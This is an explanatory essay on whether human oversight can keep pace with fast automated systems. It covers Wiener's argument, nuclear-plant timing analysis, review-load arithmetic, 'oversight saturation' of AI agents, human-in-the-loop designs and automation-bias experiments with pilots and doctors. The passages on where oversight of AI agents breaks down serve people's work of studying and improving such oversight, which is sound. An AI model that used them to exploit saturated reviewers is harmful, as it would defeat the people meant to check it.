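# Machine speed and human deliberation: whether people can still make informed collective decisions

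## Why machine speed could prevent informed decisions

Computers act faster than people and give them more to decide. Either fact could leave humans in charge in name only, because they would keep the power to stop or correct a machine but could not learn enough to use it wisely before the outcome became final. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early and still very clear version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*. The article reviewed automation's progress since his book *Cybernetics* launched the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

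Wiener argued that a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. He accepted that people may eventually understand the behaviour of any machine that can be built, but by then it may be too late to act on what they learn. People may be free to criticise the machine, yet their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He concluded that human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance to prevent disasters.

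Wiener gave two examples of people acting too late, for different reasons. A driver sees a wall, but by the time the driver has reacted and braked, the car may already have hit it. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and goes bankrupt on a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The driver has too little time to react, whereas the owner had six months but didn't know there was a problem, so a working off switch would have been little help. Wiener compared this lack of awareness to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but give no sense of where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand up.

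Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Wiener had used Samuel's checkers program, which could beat Samuel himself, as one of his main examples. Samuel's main argument, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, was that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel also wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel may well be right about the will, but the point about time holds anyway, because the owner of the bottle factory finds out too late even though the factory has no will and does exactly what it was programmed to do.

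*Trusted Autonomy in the AI Era* (2026), from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, argues that digital systems compress the time for analysis, coordination and response. According to ICDS, miscalculation now comes less often from too little information than from premature confidence in information that nobody has fully understood. Unlike Wiener's factory owner, who had no data, the decision-maker in this account has plenty, but both lack time because understanding data takes time too.

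### The argument in steps

An informed decision, in the sense that matters here, is one that people make after they have noticed the question, gathered the relevant facts, seen the options and heard the main objections. Deliberation is the weighing of reasons before deciding, alone or by exchanging them with others. With those two terms, the argument goes:

1. An informed decision has elements, and somebody has to assemble them.
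2. Assembling them takes some minimum amount of time. Call this the required time.
3. The available time runs from the moment when people could first consider the decision to the moment when they can no longer change the outcome. Computing shortens the available time, or else it multiplies the decisions that people must fit into it.
4. When the required time exceeds the available time, people defer to the machine, or decide uninformed, or decide too late.
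5. So in those situations nobody makes an informed decision in time, whatever the organisation chart may suggest.

(People also defer to machines when they have all the time in the world. Psychologists call the tendency to accept what an automated system says, in place of one's own checking, automation bias.)

The argument depends most on its claim about how computing changes the time available for a decision, because computing can also cut the time a decision requires. In *Decision Time*, the philosopher Daniel Susser (2022) gives the example of "e-discovery" tools, which help lawyers sift through the many documents in a court case. A lawyer with such a tool might be better informed by Friday than a lawyer without one would be by the end of the month. The argument therefore holds only if the available time shrinks by more than the required time, or if decisions multiply by more than the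 tools can handle. That could easily be true in one workplace and false in another.

The other weak point is the word "informed". An uninformed decision can still be correct, and deferring to a machine that is usually right may give better results than an hour of careful human thought. Someone who cares only about results can accept all five steps and still see no problem.

### How to compare the two times

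Comparing required time with available time may sound like a philosopher's device, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for it. Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe how the commission's staff estimate the chance that people at a nuclear plant will fail at some necessary action. The available time ends when a key reading would pass its safety limit if nobody intervened, and engineers typically get it from simulations of the plant. The required time comes from interviews with operators and from records of crews at work, in the plant and in simulators. Both quantities vary, so the method treats each as a probability distribution and computes the chance that the required time is at least as long as the available time:

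P(T_required ≥ T_available) = ∫ [1 − F_required(t)] · f_available(t) dt, for t from 0 to ∞

Here f_available(t) is the probability density of a deadline at time t, and F_required(t) is the probability that the crew has finished by then. The formula averages the chance that the crew is still working over all possible deadlines, weighting each deadline by how likely it is.

An invented example shows why averages mislead. Suppose the time available to a crew averages 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 5, and the time it needs averages 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 6, with both normally distributed and independent. The average crew has ten minutes to spare, but the difference between the two times has a standard deviation of √(5² + 6²), or about 7.8 minutes, so roughly one crew in ten runs out of time.

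Two features of the method would be useful outside nuclear plants. First, the software lets analysts enter a fixed number for the available time but not for the required time, because people and circumstances differ too much. Second, the method separately counts the mistakes people make when they have enough time. If P_c is the chance of such a mistake and P_t is the chance of running out of time, the overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t). Separating the two helps analysts avoid blaming speed for failures that had other causes. If a crew misreads a gauge with an hour to spare, for example, an extra hour might not have helped.

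### What changes when a group decides

Members of a group can all think at once, but they have to hear each other one at a time. If twelve people each speak for five minutes, the discussion takes an hour, plus the time needed to get everyone into the same room or onto the same call. The people who understand the problem also often lack the authority to act on it, so they have to refer it to their superiors and wait for an answer.

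Xing and colleagues count several tasks toward the time that even a small, drilled reactor crew needs for a decision. The crew has to coordinate the decision-makers, especially if there is a hierarchy or they sit in different places, reach whatever consensus the decision needs, and sometimes wait for information. A legislature faces the same demands to a much greater degree, and outsiders also have a claim to be heard. Susser summarises the sociologist Hartmut Rosa as arguing that governments face more decisions and have less time for each, which strains their capacity for democratic deliberation. Susser also cites the political theorist William Scheuerman, who argues that acceleration shifts power from legislatures to executives, and Paul Virilio, who sees speed as an instrument of power.

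A group can save time by letting one person decide. That decision might be informed, but the group wouldn't have made it.

### One short deadline, or too many cases

The driver heading for the wall has too little time for a single decision. People can also run out of time when decisions arrive faster than they can make them, even if each would be easy on its own. A reviewer who needs five minutes per case can handle any one case, but will fall behind if new cases arrive more often than that.

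The measure for this situation is the review load:

review load = (cases per hour × time needed per case) / (reviewers × one hour)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system produces 60 cases an hour, each case needs 5 minutes of checking, and there are two reviewers. Checking them all would take 300 minutes of work every hour, but the reviewers have only 120 minutes between them, a load of 2.5 times their capacity. They can check 24 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by 36 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 288 cases are waiting, which would take the same reviewers another 12 hours to clear even if no new cases came in. To keep up, they would have to spend only 2 minutes on each case.

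Delays also become long when the load is just under 1. In standard queueing theory, if a single reviewer handles cases that arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average time from arrival to completion is the average checking time divided by (1 − load). If checking takes five minutes on average, a case takes an average of ten minutes to complete at a load of 0.5, and fifty minutes at a load of 0.9. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model based on this effect. Each extra minute spent on one AI output delays everything behind it, so reviewers in the model check more selectively as the queue grows.

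Hiroki Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the same condition for institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals: the volume of submissions times the review time per submission must not exceed the reviewers' total time. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has measured the quantities together. If an institution breaks the condition, some errors go undetected. When V outputs arrive, each with a probability p of containing an error, and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, V·p·(1 − d) errors get through and the institution sees only V·p·d.

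If a system processes 60 cases an hour and makes errors in 5% of them, it makes 3 errors an hour. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of the errors will record 2.4 an hour and miss 0.6. Hurried reviewers who catch 40% will record 1.2 and miss 1.8. Missed errors triple while recorded errors halve, so a manager who watches the error log would conclude that the system is improving.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe something similar, which they call "oversight saturation", in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They write about AI agents, which are language models in a software loop that plans a step, takes it, observes the result and repeats. Agents can act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can be under way long before any particular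 failure gets through.

Naito argues that hiring more people only delays the point at which an institution's load exceeds its capacity, if the load grows by a fixed percentage a year and capacity grows by a fixed amount. The delay is surprisingly short. If the load grows at 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity postpones that point by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate, by contrast, roughly doubles the time that remains. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish that capacity will grow so slowly, and Naito's own analysis shows that the load never overtakes capacity if capacity compounds at least as fast.

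AI that checks AI is the obvious way to make review capacity compound. Naito replies that people must then verify the checker, or else they are certifying what nobody has reviewed. This objection seems hasty, because people can test a checker on a sample of cases where they know the right answer, and the time this takes need not rise with every new submission. Whether the checker stays reliable on new kinds of submissions is a real concern, but it is separate from whether people have enough hours for review.

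Naito also considers the earlier argument that nominal oversight is acceptable if the AI errs less often than humans do. He replies that in high-stakes fields the absolute number of serious failures is what counts, and this number rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. That is true, but the extra volume presumably also includes more good work, and someone would have to weigh that against the extra failures.

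Hiring more reviewers would reduce the load in the invented example, with five bringing it down from 2.5 to 1. But hiring can also slow a joint decision, because five people who must agree on one decision before a deadline will usually need longer than two people would.

### Speed is more than one quantity

Susser distinguishes four dimensions of algorithmic speed, and they bear on different steps of the argument.

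Duration is how long it takes to reach a judgment, but Susser points out that the events being judged also take time to unfold. He imagines a message that reads like a death threat until later posts reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. When the message appeared, nobody yet had access to the fact that would have settled the matter. Reaching a judgment can therefore involve waiting that more staff or software cannot shorten.

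Timing refers to when a system intervenes. An automated filter can block a post before anyone else sees it, whereas a human moderator would have removed it afterwards, argued about it, or let it stand. Fast judgment makes prevention possible where people used to rely on correction, and Susser fears that prevention will become the default without anyone having chosen it.

Frequency is how often judgments are made. Credit scores used to change about once a month, but now they can change constantly, in response to almost anything a borrower does. This gives the borrower less time to notice a falling score and act to reverse it. More frequent judgments also add more cases to the reviewers' queue.

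Lived time is how people experience the pace of the machine decisions that affect them. Susser suggests that people need time to understand a decision before they can accept or contest it, and that decisions that come too fast and too often may look illegitimate even when they are accurate. The argument is plausible, though Susser admits it is speculative.

Susser does not oppose speed in itself. The US Constitution guarantees criminal defendants a speedy trial, even if that means leaving out relevant information, while people expect legislation to be slow. With trials, society has knowingly accepted less informed decisions because waiting also does harm. How much time a decision should get therefore depends partly on values, not only on how long it takes to become well informed. Susser also warns that a fast automated decision full of errors tends to create a slow appeals process, so the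 time saved in making the decision is lost to appeals.

### Who has to act, and who can wait

Designers can connect a person to a fast machine in two main ways. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" if the machine acts unless a person stops it. The terms are common in military policy, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains how they apply to American weapons. In-the-loop weapons engage only targets that a human operator has selected, while operators of on-the-loop weapons can monitor and halt an engagement. A third category, "out of the loop", covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention.

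The first two arrangements differ in what happens when the person is too slow. If the two reviewers with a load of 2.5 spend the full five minutes on each case, they fall behind by 36 cases an hour. With a human in the loop, those cases wait, and the machine does neither harm nor good with them. With a human on the loop and no pause built in, the machine goes ahead with them even though nobody has looked at them. Requiring approval therefore looks much safer, but the growing queue puts pressure on the reviewers, who can always relieve it by approving cases after two minutes. The requirement ensures that someone approved each case but can't ensure that they understood what they were approving.

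### Four remedies

If the trouble is that one span of time is longer than another, there are only so many things to try.

People can deliberate slowly in advance and set rules that machines then apply automatically at machine speed. Wiener reached a similar conclusion, arguing that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, its owners had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. American weapons policy takes a somewhat similar approach. According to the Congressional Research Service, the "human judgment" required by the policy means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. But somebody has to foresee the situation, and a badly drafted rule does more damage when a machine enforces it perfectly. Susser draws this second point from the legal scholar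 Jonathan Zittrain, who worried that perfect enforcement would amplify errors and lock them in.

People can slow the machine. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, above which the organisation would have to introduce delays, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Naito proposes capping the amount of material that institutions admit to review. Slowing the machine gives up the benefits of its speed, which may be very small or may be the entire reason for having it.

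Training, clearer displays, and the search and summary tools that Reid and colleagues recommend for reading agents' logs can help people decide faster. But when a machine writes the summary, the reviewer depends on one system to check another. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the stream of cases and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would at least show whether the faster decisions are still informed.

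Finally, people can make the outcome reversible, which gives them more time by delaying the point after which nothing can change. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent and roll back its actions, and they would let automated policy handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo. But people also have to notice a mistake in time to reverse it. Xing and colleagues credit a reactor crew with a chance of correcting a mistake only if there is a recovery path, a cue that something has gone wrong, a crew member whose job is to watch for that cue, and enough time left after it appears. Wiener's factory owner could have stopped production on any day of those six months, but had no cue to do so. Nobody can undo a death or recall a leaked secret, so for outcomes like those, the remaining options are to set rules in advance, slow the machines or help people decide faster.

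## Automation bias: how people check a machine's advice

Automation bias affects people even when they have plenty of time to check a machine's advice, so some of the mistakes they make under a deadline would have happened anyway. Psychologists began measuring this bias in aviation, decades before doctors could ask a language model for a diagnosis.

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistakes. A commission error means following a machine's wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes an unsuitable drug because the software recommended it. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared. Researchers also use the term overreliance for accepting a machine's wrong advice, and they usually measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept.

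### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another whenever a gauge moved into a red zone.

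Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that all the other instruments were always accurate. To check a recommendation, a student only had to look at another part of the same screen.

The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on another six it gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

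The students had ten seconds to reset a gauge before it went back to normal on its own. The aided students missed four in ten, but the unaided students hardly missed anything under the same limit, so ten seconds was long enough.

On average, they guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it really announced 94%. So a belief that the aid was perfect doesn't explain why they did this.

The students did better with the aid overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events with it and 83.7 without it. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the gains and losses would have cancelled out if the aid had failed on roughly one event in five, assuming the students had treated it the same way, though they might well have become warier. The calculation also weights all mistakes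 equally, which is reasonable for the students' task but not for flying, where a mistake can mean missing an engine fire.

### Adding a second person, or a warning

An obvious remedy is to have someone else watch too. Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, studied whether crews do better than individuals, and the NASA report gives the results. Forty-eight students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, all with the aid. In each pair, the pilot flew while the co-pilot watched for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

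The pairs did no better than people working alone. On average, one- and two-person crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations.

If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so a second person should have prevented two thirds of the omission errors. Presumably both members of a pair relied on the aid at the same moments, or each relied on the other. Skitka cites earlier research on "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one such experiment, people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen when they were in groups of three as they did alone. The multiplication problems probably contributed too. A second reviewer who works separately and has nothing else to do might be much more useful than these co-pilots were.

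The same experiment tested three kinds of training. Students who learned that they could verify the aid's recommendations followed, on average, 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those who learned that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group learned about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them, and followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation made no difference.

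None of the training reduced omission errors. This may be because a recommendation prompts people to remember the warning, but nothing prompts them when the aid fails to announce an event, which was also the problem for Wiener's factory owner.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that both experts and novices show automation bias, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. It seems right that they cannot eliminate it, but reducing commission errors by a third is still worthwhile. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias, so it could help reduce these errors.

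### Why people check less

Checking takes effort, and when a machine is usually right, most checks only confirm its advice, so skipping them can be sensible. Suppose a check takes one minute, 5% of recommendations are wrong, and each error that slips through takes ten minutes to fix. Checking 100 recommendations then takes 100 minutes and saves at most 50. If each error takes an hour to fix, the same checks save up to 300 minutes, so skipping them is a mistake.

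The students in the flight simulator relied on their aid even though they underrated it, which counts against another common explanation, trust. Parasuraman and Manzey consider attention more important. People with several things to do at once tend to neglect whatever a machine seems to be handling, and the joystick task required constant attention.

People may also feel that watching for problems has become the machine's job. In the flight experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. These explanations can all be true at once. A busy person, for example, has more reason to save effort and less attention to spare. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks, time limits and trust in the system among the factors that make the bias more likely in medicine.

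Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the roles of effort and trust on 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant looked at ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions and judged whether a figure presented as an AI's was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of them came with a wrong figure. The researchers set no deadline but paid a flat fee of £1.95, so participants who finished sooner earned more per minute.

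To test the effect of effort, the researchers made half the participants type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. The extra work seems to have discouraged both justified and mistaken rejections. These participants let more errors through, as one would expect of people avoiding work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

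A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who were more sceptical missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Surprisingly, it made no difference whether the first three figures had all been right or all been wrong. Perhaps people already have a level of trust in AI when they start and don't revise it much over ten tables. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either.

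Some of the mistakes look more like ignorance than deference. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those with errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. One figure was correct for a technical reason that few participants knew, and only 21% accepted it. Every participant saw figures attributed to AI, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made on their own.

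### What an agreement rate can't tell you

Organisations often know how frequently their staff agree with a machine, because software can log it. A very high rate can occur even when staff check carefully, because if the machine is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time.

A rate of 95% doesn't prove the reviewer is good, either. Suppose the machine makes 2,000 recommendations, 1,900 right and 100 wrong. The table compares four invented reviewers, assuming that rejecting a wrong recommendation fixes the problem and rejecting a right one creates a mistake.

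| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 1,900 | 0 |
| Careful but fallible | 95% | 20 of 100 | 20 of 1,900 | 40 |
| Rejects one in twenty at random | 95% | 95 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 190 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 1,900 | 100 |

Three of these reviewers have identical agreement rates, and yet one makes no mistakes while another does worse than the machine would have done alone. If a is the machine's accuracy, r is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and q is the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects, then:

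agreement rate = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)r

The agreement rate and the machine's accuracy are not enough to work out how often people accept its correct advice and how often they accept its wrong advice. Sánchez (2026) gives a similar warning about override rates in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. Doctors may rarely override a system because they accept everything, but also because the system is accurate, the cases are simple or the workflow gives them no opportunity to disagree. They may override it often simply because they are tired of alerts.

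Researchers can measure overreliance only in cases where the right answer is known. To show that the machine caused it, they also need to know how people do without the machine. In the flight experiment, students missed 41% of the unannounced events with the aid and 3% without it, so the aid accounts for about 38 percentage points. Few medical studies provide the data to calculate this difference.

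### Doctors reading scans

One of the best-known medical experiments is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were correct, to make the product seem reliable, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

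Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

These drops probably overstate the bias. The higher percentages come from mammograms on which the radiologists had a correct suggestion, so the drops reflect the loss of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. Sánchez adds that the system made errors far more often than those in clinical use, and that no patient's health depended on the ratings.

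In a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This 32-point gap is close to the 38-point gap in the flight simulator, although the breast-screening study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

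People also defer to bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The doctors' accuracy suffered about equally in both cases. This suggests that "automation bias" may be partly a general weakness in how people take advice. If so, replacing the machine with a human adviser would not eliminate it.

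Figures from clinical work tend to be lower than Dratsch's. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. That figure excludes clinicians who had not already decided correctly, so it isn't directly comparable with overreliance. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites research on automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, a much better record than that of Dratsch's radiologists. Unnecessary treatment followed in 10% of cases.

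Radiologists who are biased toward a machine's advice can still do better with it than without it. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000), so the readers found more cancers without missing more. The trial didn't measure deaths, but it suggests that radiologists can miss some of the same cancers as an AI and still find more overall, much as the aided students got more events right.

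Relying on a machine may also make people worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group and covered only three months on either side of the change, so something else could explain the drop. If the effect is real, comparisons with unaided work will understate the harm of relying on a machine over time, because unaided work gets worse too.

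### Doctors advised by language models

A screening tool typically only marks a spot on an image, whereas a language model gives the doctor a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, that tested how doctors handle such advice.

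The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictional cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group saw error-free suggestions. The other group saw suggestions with clinically significant errors, which the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, blinded reviewers scored the answers using a rubric designed to detect uncritical acceptance of false information.

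About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower. Their training and their freedom to ignore the model were therefore not enough to protect them. But the trial can't show whether the training helped, because it included no untrained doctors. It also had no group working without the model, so part of the gap in scores may again come from the loss of good advice.

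Doctors can also fail by ignoring a model that is right. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so the doctors would have done much better if they had copied its answers.

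Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors might have prompted the model badly, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they didn't test these explanations. A warning about automation bias might have been the wrong advice for these doctors, since it could have made them trust a good model even less.

Both trials used models that are now well out of date. Newer models presumably make fewer diagnostic mistakes, but people may check a better machine less. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which automation bias was stronger when an algorithm had performed well. Fewer errors may still get through overall. For example, if a model is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors accept 30% of its errors, they accept a wrong answer in 3% of cases. If a better model is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors accept 80% of its errors, they accept a wrong answer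 in only 1.6% of cases, even though they check very little.

### Do experts resist better?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data or make decisions. Some found automation bias and others found little or none. Results for specialists also conflicted, even when the AI systems had a similar role. Ziadeh and Knoche blame much of the confusion on researchers who describe their tasks poorly and don't test the people the systems are meant for.

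Specialists can often judge a case from the raw data without an explanation from the machine. Online workers paid £1.95 to read an emissions table may not know the rules they would need to spot an error. Experts doing their own work might therefore show less bias than paid participants doing an unfamiliar task, and the electrocardiogram figures are consistent with that. But very few studies have compared the two groups on the same task, and the mammography experiments show that specialists can be badly misled.

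Sánchez proposes that the benefit depends partly on how easily people can check the machine's output. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot with little effort, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain why AI helped in the mammography trial but not in Goh's. Ease of checking can't be the only factor, though, because the students in the flight simulator could check a recommendation at a glance and still followed two thirds of the wrong ones.

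Sánchez suggests that doctors list possible diagnoses themselves before they consult the model. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves their diagnoses, and it would use up much of the time the model could have saved.

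## How time pressure changes the checking

The students in the flight simulator had enough time to check their automated aid but often didn't. People under time pressure might check even less, or check just as often but badly. Several teams have tested this by giving people the same kind of task with and without a time limit.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches from tissue slides. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Pathologists normally make the estimate quickly and by eye, so a short time limit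 is less artificial here than for most diagnoses.

The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they saw the same patches with estimates from a real AI system that was very accurate on about half of them and often far off on the rest. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half the patches.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI's wrong answer. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone corrected the answer because of the AI. The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with the AI, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared with the overreliance rates in the flight simulator.

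Of these 38 errors, 19 occurred under time pressure and 19 without it. The errors made under time pressure were larger, missing the true share by an average of 27.8 percentage points, against 19.4 for the others. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the evidence for this is thin. The errors varied so much in size that the gap between the two averages is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. With so few errors, the equal counts don't rule out an effect on frequency either.

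Across all the patches, using the AI reduced the experts' average distance from the true share from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. Hurried experts with the AI therefore did better than unhurried experts without it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone worked alone first and used the AI second.

### How far advice moves people

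An expert can also move part of the way towards a machine's advice. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI says 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A pathologist who ignores the AI has a weight of 0, and one who copies it has a weight of 1. If the pathologist reacts against the advice and lowers the estimate to 15%, the weight is −0.25.

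Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the formula that always gives a value between 0 and 1, and that matches the ordinary formula when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In the example, the pathologist would settle on 29.6% without time pressure and 30.8% with it. The effect is small, about the same size as the difference in reliance between experts with five to ten years' experience and those with ten to fifteen.

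The variant is flawed because it ignores whether an estimate moved toward the advice or away from it. The pathologist who reacted against the advice would score 0.17, as if the AI had mildly persuaded them. Careless second estimates could therefore look like reliance. However, a regression that accounts for direction gave a similar result, with the AI's weight rising from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure.

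Giving more weight to advice isn't necessarily a mistake. If the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is:

best weight = σ²_person / (σ²_person + σ²_AI)

Here σ is the standard deviation of each one's errors. The best weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate, and it goes up if time pressure makes the person less accurate.

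Time pressure raised the pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone. If 0.48 was the best weight for the unhurried experts, and errors of all sizes grew in the same proportion, then the best weight for the hurried experts was 0.54, the weight they used. The exact match is probably luck, since the calculation assumes a lot. Still, the calculation shows that the whole increase in reliance could have been a sensible response to their own estimates getting worse.

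### Seeing the advice before or after answering

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues studied whether it matters when people see an AI's advice. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they worked through a set of rules to find the medicine that matched the most symptoms. An adequate but inferior medicine earned half marks. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70.

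In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people treated aliens for 20 minutes. Some saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. Some also saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. It turned red when time ran out, but they could keep working. Overreliance here means the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people accepted.

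| Arrangement | Timer | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 0.66 | 86 | n/a |
| No AI | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | n/a |
| Advice first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice before answering, the timer raised overreliance from 41% to 59%. When they answered first, overreliance rose only from 36% to 44%, which could be chance. The timer lowered overall scores very little in both groups, but by almost a quarter among people without AI. Hurried people who saw the advice first accepted more bad recommendations, but the AI was right often enough to offset most of the harm to their scores.

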